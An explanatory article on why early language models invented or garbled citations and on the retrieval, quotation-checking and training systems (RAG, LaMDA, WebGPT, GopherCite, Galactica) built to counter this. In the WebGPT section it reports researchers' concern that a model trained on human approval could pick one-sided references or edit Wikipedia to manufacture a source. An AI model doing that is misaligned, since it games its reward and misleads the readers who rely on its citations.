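# Citation accuracy in early large language models, and the retrieval, checking and training used to improve it

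## What a citation claims and why a language model can invent one

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT, which OpenAI opened to the public in November 2022. The early chatbots could write a perfectly formatted reference list on almost any subject, but they did so without looking anything up. Many of the references were to books and articles that did not exist, and others were to real works that did not contain what the chatbot had attributed to them. Researchers call the wider fault hallucination, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Invented references are an awkward kind of hallucination because readers rely on references to check everything else.

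Since 2020, engineers have worked on the problem by adding software that finds documents and checks what the model writes about them, and by changing how the model is trained. How much either approach helps depends on what is wrong with the citation.

### Existence, details and support

A writer who cites a work for a statement claims that the work exists, that the details given for it are right, and that the work supports the statement.

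A fabricated citation is a reference to a work that does not exist. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that ranks customers by how recently, how often and for how much they buy. The model returned a 2010 article by four authors, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with a journal, volume, issue and page numbers, but no such article exists. Niimi found parts of the citation in real publications, including two of the surnames, the start of the title and the journal name, but the rest of the title and the numbers were made up.

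A corrupted citation points to a real work but gets details wrong. When Niimi asked the same model for papers on retrieval-augmented generation, it named the 2020 paper by Patrick Lewis and colleagues that introduced the technique. It gave the right title and first author, but the wrong year (2023), venue and pages. A person can still find the paper from its title. Other errors can make the work harder to find. A DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register for an article, leads nowhere or to a different paper if one digit is wrong.

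Researchers disagree on when a corrupted reference counts as a fabricated one. Niimi counted a reference as real if its title matched a real paper. *CiteAudit* (2026), a test set for programs that verify references, describes errors in two or more fields as "the most severe form of citation fabrication". The garbled Lewis reference would therefore count as a fabrication in *CiteAudit* but as partly right in Niimi's scoring. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, complain that such differences make rates of "hallucinated citations" hard to compare across studies.

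An unsupported citation gives correct details for a real work that does not support the statement. Suppose a chatbot writes that language models will never stop inventing facts, and cites *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). The paper exists and its title seems to fit, so a reader would have to open it to learn that Kalai and Vempala warn in the introduction against concluding that hallucination is inevitable.

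All three claims can hold and the reader can still be misinformed if the source is wrong. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of the old, false belief that people use only 10% of their brains. A book that repeats the belief supports the statement, so even a perfect citation checker would confirm only that the statement has a source, not that it is true.

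Some of these failures are much easier to catch than others. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that bibliographic details are among the few things a model writes that have a recorded right answer. A short program can test whether a DOI resolves to the correct paper. To test whether a source supports a statement, a person or another model has to read the source and compare it with the statement, and careful readers may disagree.

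### Writing a reference one token at a time

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, an algorithm runs the model over a vast body of text and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To write, the program computes a probability for every token it could add, picks one of the likelier ones, appends it, and repeats the process with the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of the tokens chosen at each step.

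The invented RFM article shows how this goes wrong. Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the probabilities inside GPT-4.1, so the account below is a reconstruction, but the format the user asked for fixes the order in which the model wrote the parts: author, year, title, journal, volume, number, pages.

1. The first token has to begin a surname. Surnames that occur near marketing research in the training text get more probability than others, so a plausible one comes out.
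2. After the surname, a comma and an initial are close to certain, because almost every reference in this style has them. The same goes for the brackets around the year.
3. The year itself can be any in which people published on the subject. Several are about equally likely.
4. The title opens with "RFM", since the request named it. After the colon, dozens of continuations make good marketing English, and at most one or two of them belong to an article that somebody wrote.
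5. Few journals cover direct marketing, so the name of a real one follows easily.
6. Volume, issue and page numbers have to be small whole numbers. Nothing earlier in the text indicates which.

The model chooses each token to fit the text before it, without checking at any step whether the citation matches a catalogue entry. A wrong token early in the citation becomes part of the text the model uses to choose later ones.

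A model is much more likely to get a citation's formatting right than its title or identifier, as some hypothetical figures show. If the model gives each of ten formatting tokens a 99% chance of being right, all ten will be right about 90% of the time. If it gives each correct token of a ten-token title an 80% chance, which is generous, the whole title will be right about 11% of the time. If eight digits of an identifier follow no pattern, the chance of getting them all right is one in a hundred million. OpenAI makes the same contrast with pets. A program can learn from labelled photographs to tell cats from dogs, but no number of photographs will teach it to tell an animal's birthday. Spelling and brackets follow patterns that a model can learn, whereas a DOI, like a birthday, has to be known individually.

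This applies to works that appear rarely in the training text. When the text repeats a reference often enough, the exact string becomes the likely one, and the title may then be the easiest part to reproduce. Niimi had GPT-4.1 produce 100 references on twenty computer-science topics and compared their accuracy with each paper's citation count. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the count. It began to climb steeply at around 90 citations, and from about 1,250 the model reproduced records almost word for word. Titles and first authors became accurate at the lowest counts. Journal names and the remaining authors were nearly always wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers stayed unreliable even beyond that. The accuracy of the year was unrelated to citation count. Niimi's explanation is that the model estimates when a subject was active instead of recalling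 when a given paper came out. Rao and Callison-Burch report a similar order from earlier studies, in which models did best on the title and worst on the DOI when citing real works.

The likely reason is that people mention a paper's title and lead author wherever they discuss it, but almost never write out its page numbers except in a reference list. Niimi's thresholds are rough, because the study has a small sample, covers one model and one discipline, and uses citation counts as a stand-in for appearances in the training text. Even highly cited papers can be cited wrongly. In one answer, GPT-4.1 combined the names of Ian Goodfellow and his colleagues, whose paper on generative adversarial networks has more than 19,000 citations, with a subtitle typical of survey articles, "A Review and New Perspectives". The model had apparently mixed up several well-known works with near-identical titles.

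### A floor under the error rate

Kalai and Vempala proved that, for one class of facts, better models will not eliminate this defect. A model that predicts text well must produce falsehoods about such facts at a certain minimum rate, whatever its design and even if its training data contains no errors.

Arbitrary facts can't be worked out from a rule, such as the fact that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. By contrast, anyone who has learnt the rules of arithmetic can tell that 572 is smaller than 120,523 without having seen it written down, so a model has no statistical reason to get it wrong.

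The proof builds on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing and was published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet recorded is then about 20%. Kalai and Vempala apply the same reasoning to facts. They call the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data the monofact rate, and use it to estimate how much new true text will state facts that the training data lacks.

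The other condition is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if rain falls on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear, on average, about that often in natural text. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration. A calibrated model must give statements it has never seen roughly as much probability as unseen facts have in real text. But it cannot tell which unseen statements are true, and vastly more of them are false, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

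In simplified form, the bound holds with at least 99% probability over the draw of the training data:

**hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7 ÷ √n**

Here n is the number of training documents, each of which states at most one fact. If a perfectly calibrated model is trained on a million documents about people's lunches, 500,000 of the lunches occur only once, and there are a million possible false lunches for every real one, the floor is 0.5 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 0.49. At least 49% of the lunch reports the model generates will then be false. If only 10,000 of the lunches occur once, the monofact rate falls to 0.01 and the floor to less than 0.003.

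Kalai and Vempala also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is no higher than the monofact rate, so the lower bound on errors cannot be raised much in general. Several of their assumptions favour the model, including that the training data contain no falsehoods and that the world does not change. The result depends most on a regularity assumption, that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true as far as the training data show. This assumption fails for statements about the lunches of people who eat the same thing every day. *Innovation* (2026), a later treatment of the theorem, notes that a version with weaker assumptions gives no useful bound once the training set is larger than roughly the number of unseen statements per true one.

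Publications are arbitrary in the sense the theorem requires, since no rule predicts which titles exist, but they seldom occur only once. Authors list their papers on their CVs, universities post them, and several competing indexes are meant to be complete, so even an article nobody has cited may appear in several places. Perhaps only papers from the last day or so are exceptions. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is "no inherent statistical necessity to hallucinate reference titles". References therefore resemble the second case in the example, with a floor near zero, and a model that invents a large share of them does so for some other reason. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity, since the parameters have to hold a great deal besides article titles. They also see this as a justification for letting the model consult a database of facts as it writes, even one built only from its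 own training data.

They did not count how often references occur in any real training set, so the conclusion rests on a reasonable assumption. Niimi's results are consistent with it. A paper with a few dozen citations must appear on the web many times, so the theorem does not apply to it, yet GPT-4.1 was well short of reliable recall for such papers. Evidently a model can fail to learn a reference even when the theorem does not predict an error. Thesis titles illustrate this. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three widely used models in May 2025, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title, and placed the degree at Harvard and MIT respectively. The real thesis is *Probabilistic and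 On-line Methods in Machine Learning*, from Carnegie Mellon in 2001. All three answers have the right field and the right sort of wording.

Other evidence also suggests that much of the invention is avoidable. Agrawal and colleagues asked models, in separate sessions, who had written a given title. The models often recalled the authors correctly when the work was real, but their answers tended to change when it was invented. For example, one model attributed the invented title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" to Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in one session and to Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another. If repeated questioning can expose an invention, then the model already contains some of the information needed to avoid it, and the invention is at least partly due to how the system generates its answer.

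Kalai, Nachum and colleagues later extended the theorem to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data occur exactly once, they expect a model fresh from pretraining to be wrong on at least 20% of birthday questions. They claim that errors are inevitable only for such models. A program that holds a fixed set of answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. The theorem does not apply to it because it is badly calibrated as a predictor of text. Training after pretraining can make a model behave more like this program, but less well calibrated. The usual tests discourage this behavior because they give no credit for admitting ignorance.

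### Memory, retrieved text and the harness

A model that answers from memory has only its parameters. They contain no list of documents, and no procedure traces a sentence back to the page the model learned it from. Alternatively, a program can search a collection for documents relevant to the question and add their text to the model's input before it answers. This search is called retrieval, and tying the answer to the supplied text is called grounding. A title that would otherwise be one of dozens of plausible continuations is easy to produce when it appears in the input, because the model can copy it.

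Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must err about a document it has been given, since one can compare the answer with the document and discard answers that fail. Models still make these errors, even when told to use only the document. They also rely on memory when they don't need to. Rao and Callison-Burch tested three models from 2025 and 2026 with web search switched on, and accuracy was still 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for famous ones. The gap should have been small if the models had been taking the details from the search results.

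Retrieval is one part of what engineers now call the harness. Böckeler's *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) defines the harness as everything in an AI agent except the model. An AI agent is a system in which a model can use tools and act on the results. For citations, the harness includes the standing instructions, the search tool, the store of documents and any program that checks a reference before the user sees it. The same model can cite much more accurately in one harness than in another.

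This sense of the word "harness" is recent. The word first meant the gear that directs an animal's strength, as Liu (2026) recalls in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*. In machine learning it long meant a set of programs for running tests, a usage that *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) traces in SWE-bench, a well-known test of coding ability. The AI company Anthropic used the newer sense in a title in November 2025, *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*. On 5 February 2026 the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, in *My AI Adoption Journey*, described his habit of building a fix for every mistake an agent made. He called this "harness engineering" but doubted that the industry had an accepted term for it. Six days later OpenAI published Lopopolo's post *Harness engineering* (2026).

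The meaning of "harness" is not quite settled. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) records a narrower meaning, in which the harness is only the loop that calls the model and runs its tools, and the instructions and tool descriptions are the scaffolding. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) uses "harness" for the whole layer, because the two parts do not stay separate once an agent is running. The people who built the first systems that cited sources, from 2020 on, had no such word. They wrote about retrieval and grounding, and later about scaffolding, but the search engines, document stores and filters they put around their models were harnesses in the broad sense.

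## Systems that looked up their sources, 2020 to 2022

Researchers had built most of the remedies for invented references before the public encountered the problem. By March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI and DeepMind had published systems that searched the web and excluded any quotation that did not appear on the page. DeepMind's system could also answer "I don't know" when a score fell too low. Both systems built on earlier retrieval work at Google and Facebook, which had a narrower aim.

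### Retrieval without citations

The first of these systems used retrieval to get answers right, and did not write citations. In *REALM*, Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a Google model to fill in words that had been blanked out of sentences. Before each guess, the system retrieved passages from a large collection such as Wikipedia. The blank in "the ___ at the top of the pyramid" is hard to fill from the sentence alone, but much easier with a passage that mentions "the pyramidion on top". Nobody had to label which passages were relevant, because the training algorithm raised a passage's relevance score if it made the right word more likely than retrieved passages did on average, and lowered the score if it made the word less likely.

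A few months later, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, applied retrieval to a model that writes free text. The method, usually shortened to RAG, has three steps:

1. A small neural network, the encoder, turns the question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A second encoder has already done the same for every passage in the collection. Lewis and colleagues used a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, cut into 21 million passages of up to 100 words.
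2. A search program finds the passages whose vectors best match the question's vector. The measure of a match is the inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The program keeps the top few passages, typically five or ten.
3. A language model, in this case one called BART, reads the question together with each passage and writes the answer.

In the simpler of the two versions, the probability of an answer is an average over the passages, weighted by how relevant each one appears to be:

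**P(answer | question) ≈ Σ P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)**

Suppose someone asks what currency Scotland uses. The retriever gives one passage a weight of 0.7 and another 0.3. BART would write "pound sterling" with probability 0.9 given the first passage and 0.2 given the second. The answer's overall probability is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. A user could inspect both passages, but an answer computed this way has no single source to cite.

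Retrieval improved the answers. On Natural Questions, a test built from questions people had typed into Google, RAG gave exactly the expected answer 44.5% of the time using BART, which has 400 million parameters. A model with 11 billion parameters scored 34.5% without retrieval. Lewis and colleagues could also update RAG without retraining it, by replacing its copy of Wikipedia. They tested this by asking about 82 world leaders whose posts had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. RAG named about 70% of them correctly with a copy from the right year, and 12% or fewer with a copy from the wrong year.

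The model still drew on its memory. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, RAG was right 11.8% of the time. In another test, it wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway that mentioned two of his novels. A retrieved passage strongly influenced the first token of each title, but after that no passage mattered much more than any other. Lewis and colleagues suspected that BART was finishing the titles from its parameters. When they gave BART the words "The Sun" without any passage, it wrote *The Sun Also Rises*. Finishing a title from memory is harmless for a famous novel, but a model that does this with an obscure title it began copying from a document may well produce a corrupted citation.

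*To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) credits RAG with popularizing retrieval for tasks that depend on knowledge. But neither RAG nor REALM gave readers statements with their sources attached.

### LaMDA and the bare web address

Google's LaMDA, a family of models for conversation, could attach web addresses to its replies. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes how the base model first drafted a reply. The same model, trained for a second task, then sent queries to a set of tools that included a search system, and rewrote the draft using the results.

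In one conversation, a researcher asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne. LaMDA's draft reply included the plausible-sounding claim that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró, but Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s, and Gascoigne held her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. LaMDA searched for "Miró and Gascoigne" twice and got two extracts from an Australian gallery's website, neither of which mentioned any influence on Miró. The final reply replaced the claim with a detail from one of the extracts, that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture, and included the page's address.

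LaMDA learned to do this from crowdworkers, who talked with it, looked up its claims with the same tools, and corrected its statements. If they used material from the open web, they added the address. In the evaluation, 73.2% of the replies that made claims about the world were attributable to known sources, though not necessarily to the page that LaMDA linked to. Thoppilan and colleagues also report a "citation accuracy" of 65%, which is the share of replies needing an address that gave one, whether or not the page supported the claim.

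A reader given only a web address also has to open the page and find the relevant passage. OpenAI's WebGPT, which came out a month before LaMDA, saved the passage.

### WebGPT's browser and its rule for quotations

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, a text-only web browser. At each step the model received a written summary containing the question, the part of the page currently in view and its past actions, and it replied with one command. It could search Bing, click a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back, quote a passage, or stop browsing. The model had no other memory of earlier steps.

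To quote a page, the model wrote out the text it wanted. The program looked for that text on the current page, ignoring capitalization and spacing. If the text was there, the program saved it as a reference, along with the page's title and the site's domain name. This procedure kept fabricated sources out of the reference list, since every entry came from a page the browser had open. It also removed most opportunities for corrupted references, because the model never had to reproduce a title or an address from memory.

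When browsing ended, the model received the question again with its numbered quotations and wrote an answer that cited them by number. One randomly chosen question asked why people decided that certain words were "bad". WebGPT collected five quotations from three websites and answered, in part, that every such word has its own past and that its meaning varies between cultures and families. It cited its second quotation, from Vermont Public Radio, which makes both points in nearly the same words. The program had checked that the quotation was on the page, but the model wrote its answer as free text, and the program did not check whether the sentence citing the quotation followed from it.

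GPT-3 could not use the browser's commands, so Nakano and colleagues hired contractors to demonstrate them. The contractors answered questions with a version of the same browser, producing 6,209 demonstrations at about 15 minutes each. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The contractors also compared 21,548 pairs of answers, at about 10 minutes each. The demonstrations and comparisons took roughly 5,000 hours in total.

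The references made the comparisons feasible, because without them a contractor would have had to research an unfamiliar subject from scratch to judge a long answer about it. Nakano and colleagues asked only whether each claim was supported by a reliable reference or was common knowledge. The contractors rated the support for individual claims and the trustworthiness of the sources, but the training used only their final judgment of which answer was better. Support for claims was meant to weigh heavily in that judgment, along with usefulness and coherence. Contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time.

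Nakano and colleagues first trained GPT-3 to imitate the demonstrations. They then used the comparisons to train a reward model, which reads a question and an answer with its references and gives the answer a score. The difference between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer:

**P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))**

If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. The best system used the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. It browsed and answered each question 64 times, then kept the answer that the reward model scored highest. Contractors preferred the selected answer to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's parameters so that its answers score higher. This gave a smaller gain, with a preference rate of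 58%, and added little when combined with choosing the best of 64 answers.

People preferred the best system's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. A model that only imitated the demonstrators would not be expected to pass 50%, so training on feedback had evidently improved it beyond imitation. People preferred WebGPT's answers to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time, but this comparison did not test citations, because Nakano and colleagues removed the references from WebGPT's answers to make it fair. They considered the comparison with the demonstrators more meaningful, but it too measured overall preference rather than the share of citations that supported their statements.

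The remaining errors were mostly mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources, but some came from bad sources. For example, when asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, WebGPT replied that a wish can come true "by the power of thought". Nakano and colleagues also warned that because training rewarded answers that contractors found convincing, a model could do well by choosing one-sided references. They worried that citations made the answers look more authoritative and that people would rely on them too much. They also noted that a model with access to web forms could, in principle, edit Wikipedia to create a reference for itself, though WebGPT's commands did not allow this.

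### GopherCite's enforced quotations

DeepMind's GopherCite wrote every answer as a claim, the title of a document, and a quotation from that document meant to support the claim, with special punctuation separating the three. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) built it on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and described it in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. For a question about Scooby-Doo, GopherCite gave the claim "A Great Dane dog.", the title "Scooby-Doo", and a quoted sentence that introduces the cartoon's teenagers and "their talking Great Dane named Scooby-Doo".

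The fixed form let a program control what the model wrote in each part, a technique called constrained decoding. The model could use any token in the claim. In the title, the program set the probability of a token to zero unless it continued the title of a supplied document. Inside the quotation, the model could only continue a passage from the documents, end the quotation or begin a new one. Suppose the model has copied "This Saturday-morning cartoon series featured" and the next word in the document is "teenagers". Without the constraint, the model might write "four" next, but the program blocks that continuation.

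WebGPT's program rejected bad quotations after the model had written them, whereas GopherCite's prevented the model from writing them. GopherCite needed this constraint because, even after fine-tuning (further training on good examples), its largest model quoted word for word only about 75% of the time without it.

Menick and colleagues trained the system in a loop:

1. They showed Gopher a few worked examples and had it generate tens of thousands of answers with quotations. Human raters checked whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether the quotation supported all of it. About 5,000 good answers went into the first training set.
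2. They fine-tuned Gopher on the good answers. This took only 60 training steps, because they wanted to keep the model close to the original.
3. Raters compared pairs of answers, and a smaller version of Gopher learned to predict their choices. This reward model trained on about 33,000 comparisons. Some were artificial examples that paired a claim with randomly chosen sentences, so that the reward model would learn to penalize irrelevant evidence.
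4. They used reinforcement learning to raise the main model's scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version.
5. The improved models produced new answers for raters to judge, and the loop began again. Menick and colleagues ran it four times for short answers and twice more for longer ones.

When a user asked a question, GopherCite passed it unchanged to Google Search. The model wrote many candidate answers, each from one of the top results, and the reward model chose the best. This last step is called reranking. It works like WebGPT's best-of-64 selection, and it mattered more than reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported:

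| GopherCite version | Natural Questions subset | ELI5 subset |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuned, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, reranked | 74.8% (best of 64) | 66.9% (best of 16) |

The best results were 80% on the short factual questions and 67% on the requests for explanations. Reference answers to the short questions, which people had prepared with evidence from Wikipedia, scored 83.5%. The question sets were small, with 115 and 121 questions, and the margins of error were six or seven percentage points. The ELI5 set may also have been easier than usual, because Menick and colleagues kept only questions whose top Reddit answer contained a link, which favours questions answerable from a source.

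GopherCite also used the reward model's score to decide when to abstain. If even the best candidate scored below an adjustable threshold, the system replied "I don't know". When it declined the lowest-scoring third of questions, the share of good answers among the rest rose to 90% on the short questions and 80% on the explanations. Menick and colleagues also tried using the main model's own probabilities to decide when to abstain, but the reward model's scores worked better.

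Abstaining withholds good answers as well as bad ones. If the system answers 100 short questions, about 80 of the answers are good and 20 are bad. If it attempts only 70 and gets 90% right, it gives 63 good answers and 7 bad ones, so the user avoids about 13 bad answers but loses about 17 good ones. The trade-off is better for the explanations, where the user avoids about 19 bad answers and loses about 11 good ones. Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how much worse a bad answer is than no answer.

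### What an exact quotation guarantees

A quotation can match its source exactly and still not support the claim, as two of GopherCite's comparison tests show. In the first, Menick and colleagues took correct answers to the short questions and attached a random sentence from the relevant Wikipedia article. Raters accepted only 3.5% of these pairs. In the second, they gave the original Gopher a few examples but no fine-tuning, and used constrained decoding so that it could quote only text from the documents. Raters accepted 20.7% of its answers to the ELI5 questions. Most of GopherCite's success at choosing relevant evidence must therefore have come from training and reranking based on human ratings.

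GopherCite sometimes made this mistake. When asked which day the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3", it answered "Saturday 17th March, 1977" and quoted a verse about New Zealand's defeat at Stradey Park. The verse mentions the pubs but gives no date, so it doesn't support the answer.

A quotation can also support a false claim. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported. By the test's own standard, only 22.2% were both true and informative, about the same as the 21.2% Gopher scored without quotations. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. It also said that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, citing a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

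These examples are a little unfair to the system, since a person could see the joke. Menick and colleagues found that the underlying problem was that GopherCite had to support its answer with a quotation. Hardly anyone writes a page to explain that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so only the false answer had a source. When a page debunking a misconception did exist, GopherCite could use it. For example, it correctly said that people use all of their brain, and quoted an article explaining why the 10% figure is wrong.

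WebGPT did much better than GopherCite on TruthfulQA, with 75% of its answers true and 54% both true and informative. The two teams used different models and grading procedures, which may explain part of the gap. Nakano and colleagues attribute part of WebGPT's improvement over GPT-3 to Bing's filtering and to their instructions to prefer reliable sources. GopherCite's raters did not see web addresses, and for questions answered from Wikipedia, their instructions told them to assume that Wikipedia is always correct. Training on such ratings could teach a model to find supporting text but gave it little incentive to choose reliable sources.

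The raters and the reward model also saw only the quotation, not the rest of the document. This made their work faster, but neither could detect when the next paragraph contradicted the extract. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that a quotation may be cherry-picked, for example from a study that others have failed to replicate. Like Nakano and colleagues, they suggest having a second model look for evidence against the claim. Some true statements also cannot be supported by a single quotation, which was all GopherCite could give. Showing that no US president was ever an AI researcher, for example, would require going through the occupations of every president.

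Finally, the model may not have based its answer on the quotation. Menick and colleagues say that their method makes "no attempt to guarantee" that the evidence faithfully describes why the model made its claim. GopherCite wrote the claim before the quotation, so it could have drawn the claim from its parameters, as RAG sometimes did, and then found a passage to match.

How the model arrived at a claim may not matter much to a reader who only wants to check a fact, as long as the quotation supports the claim and the source is sound. It matters more when the evidence is mixed. A model that generates an answer before looking for evidence needs only one passage that supports it, and the reader will not see the passages that disagree.

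## Chatbots that cited from memory, 2022 to 2023

The first chatbots to reach a wide audience lacked the search tools and quotation checks of WebGPT and GopherCite. In mid-November 2022 Meta opened a demonstration of Galactica, a language model for scientists, and two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT. Both wrote references from their parameters alone. Galactica's builders chose this approach deliberately, because they thought a model might eventually cite better than a search engine.

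### Galactica's case for memory

*Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with up to 120 billion parameters, trained on 106 billion tokens, most of them from 48 million scientific papers. Taylor and colleagues wanted to replace storing and searching documents with a model that had learned their contents. They knew about RAG and acknowledged a strong case for retrieval, but chose to test how well a model could do using only the knowledge stored in its parameters.

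Galactica's developers prepared the training text so that the model would learn to cite as a separate skill. Wherever a paper cited another, they wrote the cited paper's title and its first author's surname between special start and end tokens. After the words "long short-term memory", for example, the model would read the start token and then "Long Short-Term Memory, Hochreiter". Since a title always followed the start token, a user could ask for a reference at any point in a text by adding that token there. But the tokens didn't restrict what Galactica could write between them, whereas GopherCite's program had blocked every title except those of the supplied documents.

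Taylor and colleagues also tried identifying each paper by an alphanumeric code instead of its title. The model predicted titles more accurately than codes, presumably because the words in a title are related to the words around the citation. The team chose titles even though smaller versions of the model were more likely to invent titles than codes.

Taylor and colleagues then tested whether Galactica could name the right paper. In two tests, the model had to name the paper that introduced a given concept, such as the image-recognition network ResNet. In the third, it read a passage from a paper up to a citation and had to predict the cited work. They compared Galactica with a sparse retriever, which matches words, and a dense retriever, which compares vectors as RAG does. They had fine-tuned the dense retriever on 10 million pairs of passages and cited papers.

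| System | Machine-learning concepts (644) | Other scientific concepts (110) | Citations in context (1,869) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, 6.7 billion parameters | 32.0% | 60.0% | 23.0% |
| Galactica, 120 billion parameters | 51.9% | 69.1% | 36.6% |
| Sparse retriever | 30.9% | 17.3% | 5.3% |
| Dense retriever, fine-tuned | 27.6% | 11.8% | 8.2% |

Galactica easily outscored the retrievers, but the scores did not separate real papers from invented ones. A retriever that picks the wrong paper still returns one that exists. The largest Galactica model did not give the expected paper for 63% of the citations in context, and its answer in those cases could be a reasonable alternative, an irrelevant paper or an invention, all counted the same. Taylor and colleagues warned that the model still favoured popular papers and that a way of verifying its output was "critical for production applications".

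Maharjan (2024) got nearly the opposite result in *Benchmark for Evaluation and Analysis of Citation Recommendation Models*. Maharjan took single sentences from papers, replaced the citation with a placeholder, and counted how often a system's first ten suggestions included the right paper. The baseline was BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the query words they contain. In computer science, Galactica's best field, the version with 6.7 billion parameters succeeded on 4.1% of the sentences, while BM25 succeeded on 19.4%.

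Maharjan did not test the two largest versions of Galactica, but that cannot fully explain the model's low scores, because the 6.7-billion-parameter version had comfortably beaten both retrievers in the original test on citations in context. The scoring cannot explain them either, since Maharjan allowed ten guesses and the original test allowed only one.

The amount of text available to the model probably matters more. Taylor and colleagues' version could use up to 2,048 tokens before the citation, whereas Maharjan supplied one sentence. Galactica uses only the text before the citation, while BM25 could search with the whole sentence. When the citation came near the start of the sentence, Galactica therefore had almost no text to use. In Maharjan's comparison by position, it found no papers when the citation came at the start or in the middle.

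The two tests also used different papers. Taylor and colleagues sampled references at random from papers on the arXiv preprint server. Maharjan drew evenly from seven fields, five periods and ten levels of citation count, so obscure papers counted as much as famous ones. Among the most-cited papers, the 6.7-billion-parameter Galactica found 6.0% and BM25 found 12.6%. Among the least-cited, Galactica found 0.3% and BM25 found 38.2%. Galactica had to rely on what it had learned, while BM25 searched a database of millions of records that included the answers, which Maharjan gives as the main reason for BM25's lead.

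The results are compatible because a large model with a page of context can be better than keyword search at identifying the paper people usually cite for an idea, but a model's memory is unreliable for papers that few people cite. Niimi found the same dependence on citation counts in GPT-4.1.

### Three days in public

Meta promoted Galactica as able to "summarize academic literature" and write encyclopedia articles, among other tasks, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). Every output carried a small-print warning that language models "are prone to hallucinate text". Scientists who tried the demo began posting its mistakes on Twitter almost immediately.

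Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, collected several examples of Galactica's errors in a thread. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* describes articles in the thread that sounded authoritative but had no research behind them. Some of their citations named real authors and linked to nonexistent papers and code. A critic quoted in AI Business' *Meta’s Galactica AI Criticized as ‘Dangerous’ for Science* worried that two real researchers would "get citations for papers they didn't write" and that genuine papers would then repeat those citations. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told the same outlet that such fluent errors were "entirely predictable".

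The Decoder's *Danger to science* quotes researchers who argue that looking for information is a social activity with varied goals, and that engineers should not reduce it to matching and generating text. On this view, Galactica would be a poor substitute for search even if it never invented a reference.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, defended the model. According to *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model*, he pointed out that the misuse people had long feared from language models had largely not happened. That was a fair answer to the fear of deliberate fakery. It did not address Black's examples, because an honest scientist who asked for a summary could still get a false reference.

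On 17 November, Papers with Code, the Meta group that ran the demo, said it had "paused the demo for now" (*Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days*, 2022). Researchers could still obtain the models.

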